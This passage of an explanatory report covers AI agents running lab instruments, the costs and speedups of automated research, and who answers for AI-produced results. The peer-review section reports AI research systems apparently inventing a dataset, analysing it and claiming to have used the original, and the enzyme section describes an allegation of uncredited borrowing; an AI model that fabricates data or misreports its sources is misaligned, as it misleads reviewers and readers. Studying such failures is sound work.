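Genentech, a biotechnology company, automated the protein assay itself. Claude found pipetting speeds that company experts considered reasonable, about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for a protein solution. It also recovered from some ordinary errors, such as failing to pick up a pipette tip. But when bubbles caused an error, Claude treated it as a software fault and tried again in the same well with different settings, which produced more foam. Researchers had to explain that the problem was physical and that Claude should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude applied the advice for the rest of the run, and the team saved it as a reusable instruction. At QuEra, too, Claude could not diagnose hardware faults.

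### How much the pilots establish

All these figures come from Anthropic and its partners, who volunteered to try the standard and decided what to publish. They published failures too, which makes the accounts more credible. But none of the pilots compared MHS with another interface controlled by the same agent, so some of the improvement could come from better coding agents rather than from the standard. Carnegie Mellon's eight hours, for example, included writing the drivers, and Claude may be able to write SiLA 2 drivers quickly too.

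Zhu and Cai call MHS an interface proposal, not evidence that anyone has standardised physical autonomy. They point out that a driver can't work out the right safety limits for itself or guarantee that the user's notes are complete. If someone enters the wrong maximum speed, the driver will enforce it. They want safeguards that don't depend on the model, including certified interlocks and emergency stops. They also want information about how recent and how uncertain each sensor reading is, and a way to rehearse commands without moving anything.

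noze notes that outsiders can't yet judge the standard's text, licence or security model, or test whether a driver complies. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* adds that in late August there was no firm release date and no announced arrangement for governing the standard. Anthropic plans to make it open source, but no public release seems to have followed so far.

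MHS also has competitors. *Lingua Franca for Science Labs* describes the Science Context Protocol from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, an open standard that links agents to databases, tools and laboratory devices. If manufacturers adopt different standards, laboratories will need software to translate between them, although that would still be less work than translating between hundreds of instruments.

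### What written protocols leave out

Genentech's bubbles are an example of knowledge that technicians use every day but seldom write down. Cristian Ponce, chief executive of the automation company Tetsuwan Scientific, gives other examples in Mint's *Anthropic's new AI system lets lab machines talk to each other*. To pipette a liquid properly, a robot's program has to account for how thick the liquid is, how fast to draw it up and exactly where to put the tip.

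Laboratories can measure some of this knowledge, but doing so can take a lot of work. According to noze, Tetsuwan made 9,143 dispenses of four liquids to tune its software, which then predicted the precision of repeated dispensing about 12% better than the manufacturer's specification did. The company also gave its system a camera. When the camera detected bubbles in a tube, the system looked for other connected machines and proposed spinning the tube gently in a centrifuge. So an agent can handle bubbles if it has a sensor to detect them and some knowledge of what to do next.

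In *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to supply such knowledge in advance. Their system, ProtoPilot, turns a request into a protocol, then into a procedure a person could follow, then into a procedure for particular machines, and finally into code. Automated checks between these stages send faulty parts back for revision. A library of skills, based partly on experts' rules, helps the system replace vague wording with numbers and decide where to put each item on the robot's deck.

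The team tested ProtoPilot on 294 tasks derived from 98 expert protocols. To pass, the code had to have valid syntax, use the quantities in the procedure, and load in the manufacturer's software without conflicts, such as two items in one position or a volume that the pipette couldn't deliver. ProtoPilot passed 96.6% of the tasks, and the best rival system passed 64.6%. No general-purpose model passed more than 35%, even though those models' code scored between 77 and 86 out of 100 for quality. On 34 further tasks for each of four makes of robot, ProtoPilot passed between 85% and 91%.

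A pass means only that the robot would accept the code, so the team also ran experiments to see whether the procedures worked. In the simple ones, bacteria grew in all 96 wells of a plate, and 15 of 16 planned mutations succeeded. A longer project, to assemble four pieces of DNA and put them into bacteria, failed at two points. First, the primers (short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts) also produced an unwanted fragment, and ProtoPilot redesigned them. Later, bacteria covered the plates and grew on a control plate that should have stayed empty. ProtoPilot attributed this to an antibiotic that had stopped working and too much liquid on the plates, and its revised procedure solved the problem.

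No check on the code could have revealed that the antibiotic was inactive. Even after the repair, DNA sequencing confirmed only 29 of the 48 colonies that had passed an earlier test. This wasn't a serious problem, because each of the four pieces needed only one correct colony, but it shows why the physical check had to stay in the workflow. Users also still had to answer questions about sequences, reagents and equipment before the robots started. Jiang and colleagues built both the system and the benchmark.

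ProtoPilot relies on machines built for pipetting. A robot that could work at an ordinary bench would need much less special equipment, but it is harder to develop. *AutoBio* (Lan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated biology laboratory for testing vision-language-action models, which convert camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It includes transparent containers and changing instrument displays, and its tasks have three levels of difficulty. The models had significant weaknesses in precise handling, visual reasoning and following instructions. *DexBioLab* (2026), another simulated laboratory, adds flames, vapour and bubbles, which earlier robot tests seldom included.

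Knowing the science doesn't guarantee skill with the equipment either. Zhu and Cai cite a 2025 study of AI agents that operated an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a tiny probe across it. How well the agents answered questions about the field did not reliably predict how well they did the laboratory work, and they sometimes departed from their instructions.

### Data, staff and approval

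An agent that can control every instrument still needs to know what the laboratory has already done. The records of that work may be in paper notebooks, personal spreadsheets and files that only one manufacturer's software can open, and two groups may use different names for the same sample. Someone has to reconcile these records and, if they include patients' details or a company's secrets, decide which ones the agent may see.

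Scientists seldom publish failed experiments, so an agent that relies on the literature will propose some that other laboratories have already tried without success. The yeast researchers at Chalmers avoided one such repeat because their own database contained the negative result. A laboratory can easily keep a database like this for automated experiments, since the software records every run, but it has much less reason to share the data, especially if competitors would benefit.

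Automation also changes which staff a laboratory needs. Jonah Cool of Anthropic told the Financial Times that advanced microscopes can have hundreds of mirrors, motors and lasers, and normally need specialist engineers to run them (Goel, *Anthropic's new AI tool can conduct scientific experiments*). Agents may reduce the time these engineers spend on software, but someone still has to clean, calibrate and repair the machines, and the pilots suggest that agents are weakest at diagnosing physical faults. A small research group may therefore lack the staff to repair its robots even if it can connect them in a day.

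Institutional committees must also approve experiments that involve animals, human participants or certain kinds of genetic engineering before they start. They normally approve a particular plan, but a closed loop changes the plan after every round. For low-risk work, a committee could approve a range of organisms, ingredients and doses, and software could reject anything outside it. This is much harder to justify in experiments with patients, since an ethics committee usually has to approve a change before researchers make it. Generated code also needs review for biological hazards. On the developers' automated assessment, ProtoPilot's code scored 94.8% for machine safety but 87.8% for biological safety.

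Within an approved project, someone must decide how often a person has to confirm the agent's actions. The system in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* asks the scientist to approve every command that changes an instrument's state. This works for a short session at a bench. AutoDNA's longest demonstration took 9,365 steps over almost a week. At five seconds each, a person would spend 13 hours approving them, at all times of day and night. At QuEra, Claude stopped to ask permission for slightly risky actions, and some experiments sat idle until morning. The team still preferred an overly cautious agent to a careless one.

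Frequent requests can also make approval less effective. Zhu and Cai warn that a person who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds, but seeing only the overall plan won't reveal a wrong number in a command. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a compromise in which software first tests the whole script on a digital twin, a simulation that tracks the state of the real equipment. In supervised runs, an operator then approves that exact script, and the software checks the commands against the twin again before sending them to the robots. This reduces hundreds of decisions to one, but it can't catch anything the simulation leaves out, such as foam.

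### Adapting old laboratories or building new ones

A laboratory can connect agents to the equipment it already has. *PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes how researchers did this, without modifying the hardware, for a commercial instrument that identifies the chemicals on a surface by firing ions at it. Claude Opus 5 could request only a limited set of operations. Software carried these out through the manufacturer's own program, partly by operating its on-screen controls, using only commands that a person could have given by hand. This approach is cheap and keeps the instrument available to people, but an update that moves a button could break it. Someone also has to load the samples unless the laboratory adds a robot.

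Designers of a purpose-built laboratory can avoid many of these problems by choosing compatible machines and placing them within reach of the robots. Ginkgo did this with its robotic arms and tracks. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago has built several such laboratories for materials, chemistry and biology. AZoM reports that Argonne's researchers first test new arrangements of robots in a separate room, using water or other harmless liquids. The researchers said the whole system was not yet faster than a human scientist, although it could work through the night.

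However, a laboratory designed around one workflow may be poorly suited to the next project. Dion Antonopoulos, who directs Argonne's biosciences division, imagines a warehouse of robots that could combine many kinds of experiment, but he is wary of turning research into a production line because scientists often need to change direction. Standards such as MHS could make purpose-built laboratories more flexible if they let staff replace one instrument without rewriting the software for the others.

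Shared laboratories would let more scientists use robots without each group having to buy and maintain them. In a cloud laboratory, users send instructions over the internet and staff on site look after the equipment. In 2023, Carnegie Mellon University announced plans for one with more than 200 pieces of equipment, the first at a university. The *SDL Futures Workshop Report* (2025) argues that self-driving laboratories must become widely accessible to fulfil their promise. Remote access suits chemistry that starts from standard ingredients particularly well. It is less suitable for fresh tissue that may not survive shipping, or for projects where the scientist needs to look at an odd result and try something the available machines can't do.

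## What does automated research cost, and how much faster would it make science?

Running an AI agent is often the cheapest part of automated research. The cost of a usable result also includes experiments, people to check the work, and failed attempts. In mathematics, most of the money goes on failed attempts. At the big machine-learning companies, the largest cost is usually computing power. In chemistry it is usually laboratory work, and in clinical research it is usually the trial itself. Slow stages also limit how much time AI can save. If reading and analysis become ten times faster, a typical laboratory project may run only 1.4 times as fast overall.

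### What goes into the cost of a result

Suppose each attempt costs a for model use, x for computing, materials and equipment, and v for human checking. If a share s of the attempts produces a usable result, the average cost of a usable result is:

(a + x + v) / s

When the agent fails, the laboratory tries again or moves on to another problem, rather than having someone step in to do the work as in the earlier break-even formula.

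Kosmos, the data-analysis agent, cost $200 a run at launch, and the scientists who evaluated it judged an average of 34 statements per report. If each statement takes half an hour to check and a scientist's time costs $60 an hour, checking one report costs about $1,000. That is five times the price of the run, so making the run free would cut the total by only a sixth.

Developers often don't publish enough data to use this formula. Ding and colleagues cite audits that found evaluations of agents often leave out cost.

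### Mathematics: paying for failed attempts

The most complete public figures come from a benchmark by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website of Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. An agent must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each made one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, one for $218 in 15 hours and one for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models solved none.

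In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, based on two solutions from 68 attempts at $300 each, or about $20,000 in total. The run actually cost about $37,000. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software measured spending at the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at the $300 limit had really used $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom exclude a third solution, which cost $405, from the score because it went over the limit.

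Epoch then made many more attempts with larger budgets and different versions of the agent. Astra solved five conjectures in all, and the total cost exceeded $220,000. The cost per solution therefore depends heavily on which attempts one includes.

| Attempts included | Total cost | Solutions | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest success on each solved conjecture | $1,586 | 5 | $317 |
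| Benchmark run, if every attempt had stopped at $300 | about $20,000 | 2 | about $10,000 |
| Benchmark run as it happened | about $37,000 | 3 | about $12,000 |
| All attempts | over $220,000 | 5 | over $44,000 |

The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600, or 2% of the total. A company that reported only its cheapest successes could accurately quote a price per solution less than a hundredth of the price with failed attempts included. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained in a 2026 lecture that only AI successes get announced and that the costs are often undisclosed.

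The cost per solution also rose once the easier problems were solved. The benchmark run found three of the five solutions, so the remaining $180,000 or more yielded only two, at over $90,000 each. This slightly overstates the increase, because some of that money was spent solving the first three again.

Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that $10,000 may be a modest price for solving an important open problem. If a mathematician costs an employer $120,000 a year, $10,000 would pay for one month of work, and specialists have spent far longer than that on many of these conjectures. But $10,000 is the price of solving some conjecture on the list, and the buyer can't choose which one. Astra solved one conjecture on all six attempts and another on all four, but it solved none of 56 others in a total of 172 attempts.

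A different system may have been able to solve some of those 56. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, 12 more than Astra had solved in Epoch's attempts. Many of the solutions came from the large collection of proofs that OpenAI released that month.

Checking a proof in Lean costs almost nothing, but using Lean can make each attempt more expensive, because the agent may have to prove standard results that Lean's library lacks. When an OpenAI model disproved a famous Erdős conjecture about distances between points, the written proof was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines of code.

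The alternative is to pay experts. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished mathematics, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each. If a report takes one day of a referee's time, at $500 a day, checking one submission costs $1,000 to $1,500, several times Epoch's $300 budget for an attempt. Experts also have to study the proofs that Lean accepts, and Adamczewski and Bloom write that this work has only begun for the five solutions.

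### Machine learning: computing power and researchers' time

OpenAI has published figures on how much its researchers use coding agents. The August figures below come from OpenAI's September report, the September figures from TechRadar, and the October figures from OpenAI's November report.

| 2026 | Daily use by the median researcher | Daily use at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
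| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

These are the prices an outside customer would pay, not what the agents cost OpenAI to run. "Researcher" also includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day per researcher comes to $600,000 a year, and $23,000 a day comes to almost $6 million. Few university groups could spend that much on each member.

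Much of this use comes from running several agents at once. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that daily agent time per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at the same time.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep these agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The choices were hypothetical, so the answers may exaggerate, but they suggest that staff value the agents highly.

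Even so, agents are probably not the main expense at a company that trains very large models. Experiments on those models need many GPUs, and a failed experiment takes up GPU time that another could have used. Demand for that time is high. When new security rules in August cut OpenAI's GPU time for experiments on Astra-class models by 59% in a week, researchers moved other work onto the free machines and made up about 85% of the reduction.

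People's time may be the largest cost in a small academic project. In the shadow evaluations, the first two agents each used less than $1,500 of model credits, while the researchers spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs. At $60 an hour, that is more than $6,000. Most of that time went into understanding why the agents had failed. An ordinary reviewer would spend far less, but even ten hours per paper would cost $600.

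### Chemistry and clinical research: paying for the experiment

In chemistry, every experiment uses materials and machine time, and the cost of machine time per experiment depends on how many experiments the machines run. Suppose a robotic laboratory costs $1 million to buy, lasts five years, and needs $150,000 a year for maintenance and technicians, for a total of $350,000 a year. Before materials, each reaction costs $3.50 if the laboratory runs 100,000 a year and $70 if it runs 5,000.

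With another $2 of materials per reaction, a batch of 384 would cost about $2,100 in the busy laboratory and $27,600 in the quiet one. A shared mistake like the one that made nearly all of Molecule.one's 384 experiments fail would waste most of that money. Having a chemist spend an afternoon looking for such a mistake before the robots start is cheap by comparison.

This is also the economic case for remote laboratories. A single research group seldom has 100,000 reactions to run, but many groups sharing the same machines might. They would have to pay for shipping and on-site staff, so a group with steady work of one kind could spend less by using its own equipment. The 40% saving that Ginkgo and OpenAI reported covers only ingredients, so it doesn't show whether the whole robotic process was cheaper than working by hand.

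In clinical research, the cost of running AI models is a small part of the total. If a trial costs $20 million and one candidate drug in ten succeeds, each success costs $200 million in trials. An AI system that raised the success rate to 12% by choosing better candidates would cut that to $167 million. Even if the sponsor spent $1 million on models for every trial, each success would cost only $175 million. Free models that chose candidates no better than people do would save almost nothing.

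### Why cheaper tokens may not make results cheaper

AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, although the size of the drop varied widely between tasks.

That comparison holds performance fixed, but researchers often want the best model available. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Astra was still the better purchase for Epoch's Erdős problems because Sol solved none of them. A laboratory that always moves to the newest model may never pay the lower prices, though it may get results it couldn't have had before.

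The number of tokens per task also changes. If the price of a token falls tenfold but a newer model uses 20 times as many tokens on the same task, the task costs twice as much. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) therefore builds a price index per task by multiplying each model's list price by the number of output tokens the model needs to complete a fixed set of tests. The token counts date from July or August 2026, but for 66% of the observations, the index applies them to an earlier month. If a model became wordier or more concise after its release, the index would miss the change.

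The scaffold can matter as much as the model's price. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) calculates what agents cost on data tasks at list prices from October 2026. A basic agent cost $8.46 per task with Astra, $0.34 with GPT-5.5 and about $0.055 with GLM. With GPT-5.5, the cost rose to $2.67 when the scaffold compressed the earlier part of each run, because the agent kept rechecking its work. It reached $5.27 when the scaffold also divided the work among several agents. Two laboratories could therefore use the same model at the same token price, and one could pay 15 times as much per task. Adding a description of what the data meant halved the cost with Google's Gemini, from $0.39 to $0.19.

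People also use agents more when the agents become cheaper or more capable. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use quadrupled between August and October, which shows that a research budget can grow quickly even while older models get cheaper. Each result didn't necessarily become more expensive, since the researchers may have completed far more work.

### A 100-day project

Suppose a laboratory project takes 100 days, with 30 for reading and analysis, then 50 for experiments, then 20 for checking.

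| Change | Reading and analysis | Experiments | Checking | Total days | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 50 | 20 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Reading and analysis ten times faster | 3 | 50 | 20 | 73 | 1.4 |
| Experiments three times faster as well | 3 | 16.7 | 20 | 39.7 | 2.5 |
| Ten extra days of checking | 3 | 16.7 | 30 | 49.7 | 2.0 |

Computer scientists know this pattern as Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

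1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose reading and analysis take up 30 days of a 100-day project. Even if AI did all of that work instantly, the project would still take 70 days, so it would be only about 1.43 times as fast. If AI did the work ten times faster, the project would take 73 days, just three more than if the work were instant.

After both improvements, checking takes half of the remaining 39.7 days. Halving the checking time would raise the overall speed from 2.5 to 3.4 times the original. The ten extra days in the last row could arise if scientists don't trust an agent's analysis and repeat part of it.

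Mistakes in the design would lose more time than that. Suppose AI speeds up only the desk work, saving 27 days per project, but one project in three has to repeat its 50 days of experiments because the agent overlooked something. The repeats add about 17 days to the average project, which brings it to almost 90 days and cancels more than half of the saving.

AI could increase the number of projects a scientist completes by more than it speeds up each one. If technicians run the experiments, the scientist in this example spends 50 days on each project and can complete five in a 250-day working year. With AI doing the desk work in three days, the scientist would need only 23 days per project and could complete almost 11. That is more than twice as many, even though each project is only 1.4 times as fast. But the laboratory would also need twice the capacity for experiments, or the extra projects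 would have to wait.

The stages of real projects overlap more than they do in the table, and a good idea early on can remove months of experiments. The basic arithmetic still holds, but for both reasons a real project could gain more than the table shows.

### Has more activity led to more output?

Evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes mostly from software and AI research. The slow stages in these fields are shorter than in a laboratory, so AI should help more in them than in biology.

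People do much more with AI, but how much more they achieve is harder to measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents more than double a researcher's total effective output. That is a large gain, although the lower bound of twofold is far below the eightfold increase in code. The estimate assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

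Workers' estimates are similar. In a survey by METR (2026), people in technical jobs estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated the benefit. An early look at respondents' public work also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

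Trials with developers have found smaller effects. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later study, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks AI probably did speed up the work by late 2025, because the experiment may have missed the developers and tasks that benefit most.

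One measure of an AI company's output is how fast its models improve. TechRadar's *OpenAI affirme que ses agents IA peuvent réaliser presque la moitié* compares two indices that each combine many test results. OpenAI's internal index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, a small difference compared with an elevenfold rise in agent time. The comparison is rough because the indices use different tests, and models that benefited from the latest agents may not have appeared yet. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments than ever in August, but the company had more computing power too.

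METR's assessment of Anthropic, which put progress at about 1.9 times the historical rate, is the best evidence of a larger effect. It relies partly on unreleased Anthropic models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump and otherwise no change in pace. He also reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis supporting that finding.

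OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and, along with computing power, to become the main limits on progress. It says agents have eased one limit. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance has fallen and one team has stopped holding them.

Better AI could speed up the research that produces it, and if this effect were strong enough, progress would keep accelerating on its own. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the effect would have to be five to ten times stronger than it is now to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be wrong too. There is less reason to expect such a loop in most other sciences, because a discovery about proteins or batteries doesn't make the next experiment on them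 much faster.

Measuring how much AI speeds up human researchers would require comparing the same researchers working with and without it. This would be the most informative comparison, but it is hard to organise, and none of these figures comes from it. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", which concerns the point at which agents become more expensive than people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that this measures what AI can do on its own and provides very little information about how much AI speeds up human researchers.

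### When cheap attempts can replace slow ones

The 100-day example assumes that AI does the same project faster. A supporter of automation could reply that AI will do research differently. A system could try a million ideas on a computer and keep the one that works, instead of spending 50 days testing one carefully chosen idea.

In mathematics and program search, where checking is inexpensive, systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have already improved on results that had stood for decades, according to *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026). In biomedicine, the paper says, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

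Even when checking is cheap, more attempts help only if the system has some chance of success. Astra solved two of the five Erdős conjectures in only one of three attempts each, so stopping after a single failure would often have missed those solutions. At that rate, six attempts would have about a 91% chance of at least one success. But the 172 failures on other conjectures suggest that many of those were beyond the system, and paying for more attempts would probably have wasted money.

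In laboratory science, a computer simulation can sometimes serve as a cheap first test. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate compounds, ten of which work, and each physical test costs $500. Testing them all costs $500,000, or $50,000 for each working compound. Suppose also that a simulation costs $1 per compound, and half of the working compounds are among the 100 it ranks highest. Simulating all 1,000 and physically testing only those 100 costs $51,000 and finds five working compounds, at about $10,000 each. If the simulation were no better than chance, the laboratory would spend the same $51,000 and find only one on average.

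A cheap test, such as a simulation, can replace a slow one to the extent that it predicts the slow one's result. In chemistry, a laboratory can often check this within weeks by running both tests on the same compounds. It also has to test some compounds that the simulation ranked low, because otherwise it can't tell how many good ones it is rejecting. In clinical research, the slow test may be whether patients are alive in five years, so a team would need years of results to learn whether its simulation is any good. Old trials can supply some of those results, but mostly for drugs similar to those already tried.

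## Who vouches for a result that an AI system produced?

When scientists publish a result, they normally offer evidence that it is true, take credit for it and agree to answer for it if it is wrong. When an AI system produces the result, these roles can be split between different parties. A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true before any mathematician has understood the proof. The credit may go to a company or its model, and neither the model nor the proof checker can answer for a mistake. Journals deal with this by holding human authors responsible for everything an AI system contributes, but this protects readers only if the authors or reviewers can check the work.

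### Why journals refuse AI authors

Many medical journals follow the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. The committee's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2026) require every author to meet four conditions.

| What an author must do | Could an AI system do it? |
|---|---|
| Contribute substantially to the design, or to gathering, analysing or interpreting the data | Yes, as Robin did |
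| Draft the paper or revise it critically | Yes |
| Approve the final version | Only in form, since its approval commits nobody |
| Agree to be accountable for the work, so that any questions about its accuracy or integrity are investigated and resolved | No |

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, gives similar reasons: an AI tool can't take responsibility for a paper, and because it isn't a legal entity, it can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. The American Mathematical Society has since adopted COPE's February 2023 statement, according to the society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Under the statement, as Oklahoma State University Library quotes it, authors are fully responsible for the parts an AI tool produced and liable for any breach of publication ethics.

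The ban on AI authors was still in place in late 2026, and the newer rules mostly concern how people use AI and disclose it. In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI with separate parts for authors, reviewers and editors. The academic publisher John Benjamins' *AI Policy*, last updated in July 2026, requires authors to declare any AI tool they used in the research or the writing. According to *Top 100 Publishers' Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Springer states that language models "do not currently satisfy" its authorship criteria, which leaves room for a change.

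One objection to the ban on listing AI systems as authors is that journals already list people who died before publication. Their co-authors answer for them, and people could do the same for an AI system. But the dead authors could have been held to account when they did the work and had reputations to lose, which gave them a reason to be careful that an AI system lacks. The stronger objection is that the ban can hide who did what, because a paper that an AI agent wrote almost alone may list the same names as one that people wrote with a little AI help. Crawford, Purvis and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Statement for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, warn that AI has weakened the cues readers used to infer who wrote a text and who is accountable for it.

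Agents4Science, the 2025 conference that accepted a paper by Trehan and Chopra's agents, reversed the rule and required an AI system as first author. This let the organisers study AI-led research openly, whereas the usual rules give authors some reason to play down what an AI system did. But people remained responsible for the work even though an AI system received the credit of first authorship. People had supervised and edited Trehan and Chopra's paper, and a reader who found a mistake would have to write to those people.

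### Can peer review carry the load?

If authors don't check an agent's work properly, the next safeguard is the reviewers, who were already short of time before agents started writing papers. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, received about 9,500 submissions in 2020 and about 21,600 in 2025. If each paper gets four reviews and each review takes five hours, the 2025 round needed 432,000 hours, or about 240 years of full-time work. Kirgis and colleagues note that growth has made it harder to match papers with qualified reviewers, and that NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line.

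In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The conference rejects most papers, so two committees can agree on most decisions and still disagree about many of the papers they accept. Suppose each committee accepts 25% of papers and they disagree on 25%. Each then accepts 12.5% of papers that the other rejects, which is half of what it accepts. Committees that accepted a quarter of papers at random would disagree on 37.5%. Review is therefore better than chance, but one acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is good.

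Acceptance by peer reviewers is even weaker evidence when the developer can try many times. If a mediocre paper has a 15% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 80% chance of getting at least one accepted, and needn't mention the others. Undark reports that reviewers accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute, without knowing their origin. That is much stronger evidence than one success from an unknown number of attempts, although people had contributed to the papers to varying degrees. Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of a leading language-processing conference in 2025, with people helping to prepare the manuscript and reply to the reviewers.

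Reviewers also can't catch problems that aren't visible in the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues gave two AI research systems a dataset with noise deliberately added. One system, The AI Scientist-v2, reported accuracies of 95% and sometimes 100%, which the noise made impossible. Both systems seemed at times to have invented a dataset, analyzed it and then claimed in the paper to have used the original. Shah and his colleagues knew about the noise, but an ordinary reviewer would have seen only an excellent result. Shah wants journals and conferences to audit the logs and code of AI-produced research, which would catch a swapped dataset but make each review take longer.

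Invented references are much cheaper to catch. Journals could have software look up every reference before a paper goes to reviewers.

Institutions have also started to limit submissions. From September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of biomedical research, limited each lead investigator to six applications a year, after one person had submitted more than 40 in a single round. It also stopped considering applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicant's own ideas. In October 2025, arXiv, an online archive for papers that have mostly not been peer reviewed, stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. CVPR, a computer-vision conference, set a limit of 25 submissions per author that year. Limits per person apply equally to careful and careless work. They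 also work only if every paper has a human author, which is a practical reason not to list AI systems as authors.

### Reviewers that share the author's blind spots

AI reviewers could make up for the shortage of reviewing time. In the shadow evaluations, they found many of the faults that the human experts found, although nobody tested them on good papers.

An AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the AI system that wrote the paper, especially if both use the same model. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If they miss them independently, only 4% of errors get past both. If they always miss the same ones, 20% do, and the second reviewer catches nothing new, even though the paper appears to have been checked twice. Using models from different companies should help, but these models learn from much of the same text, so their errors probably overlap somewhat.

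The shadow evaluations partly support this objection. The reviewing subagent noticed flaws that the main agent had missed, but seems to have shared its poor sense of how serious they were. An editor could therefore use AI reviewers to list possible faults and leave people to judge how much each one matters. To find out how often reviewers miss the same errors, a journal could plant known errors in papers and record which human and AI reviewers find each one.

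### The dispute over an enzyme

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). Within days, a biologist in Copenhagen replied that he had been studying the same system for four years and had described it to Claude.

Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. Anthropic's biologists gave Claude five examples and asked for interesting new ones. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents worked through more than 200,000 known reverse transcriptases in 21 hours and narrowed roughly 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent noticed an unusual repeating pattern of DNA beside one of the enzymes, in a group of very large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme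 was already known, but the repeats and a partner gene next to them were new. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, has six human authors, as the authorship rules require, which is odd given that its title credits AI agents with the discovery.

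Mario Rodríguez Mestre, of the University of Copenhagen, calls the same enzymes "jumbotrons". He first came across them in 2022, and the next year a company he advised filed a patent that covered them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. He and his colleagues noticed the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement but hadn't published. In the meantime he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the system. Claude could also reach project files and messages in his Google Drive and Slack accounts, he told the Anadolu news agency in an interview published in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026).

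Mestre is suspicious because the work overlaps so closely. The systems are rare, and their repeats are hard to tell from random sequence, so he doubts that agents could have found them so quickly unaided. Claude also supported its finding with data from a 2022 experiment that his group had analysed a year earlier for the same purpose. The New York Times reviewed his messages and other records, which seem to show that he used Claude extensively in this research.

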